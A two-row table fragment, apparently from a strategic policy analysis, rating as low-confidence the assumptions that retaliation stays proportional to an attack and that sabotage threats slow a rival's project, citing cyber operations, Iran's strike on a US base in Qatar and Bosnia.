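| The response will be no larger than the attack | Responses to severe cyber operations; Iran's attack on the US base in Qatar | Low, since only six of the most severe cyber attacks drew a known cyber response, and Iran was much weaker than the United States |
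| The threat of sabotage alone will make the rival slow its project | Bosnia; concessions after 4 per cent of cyber operations | Low |
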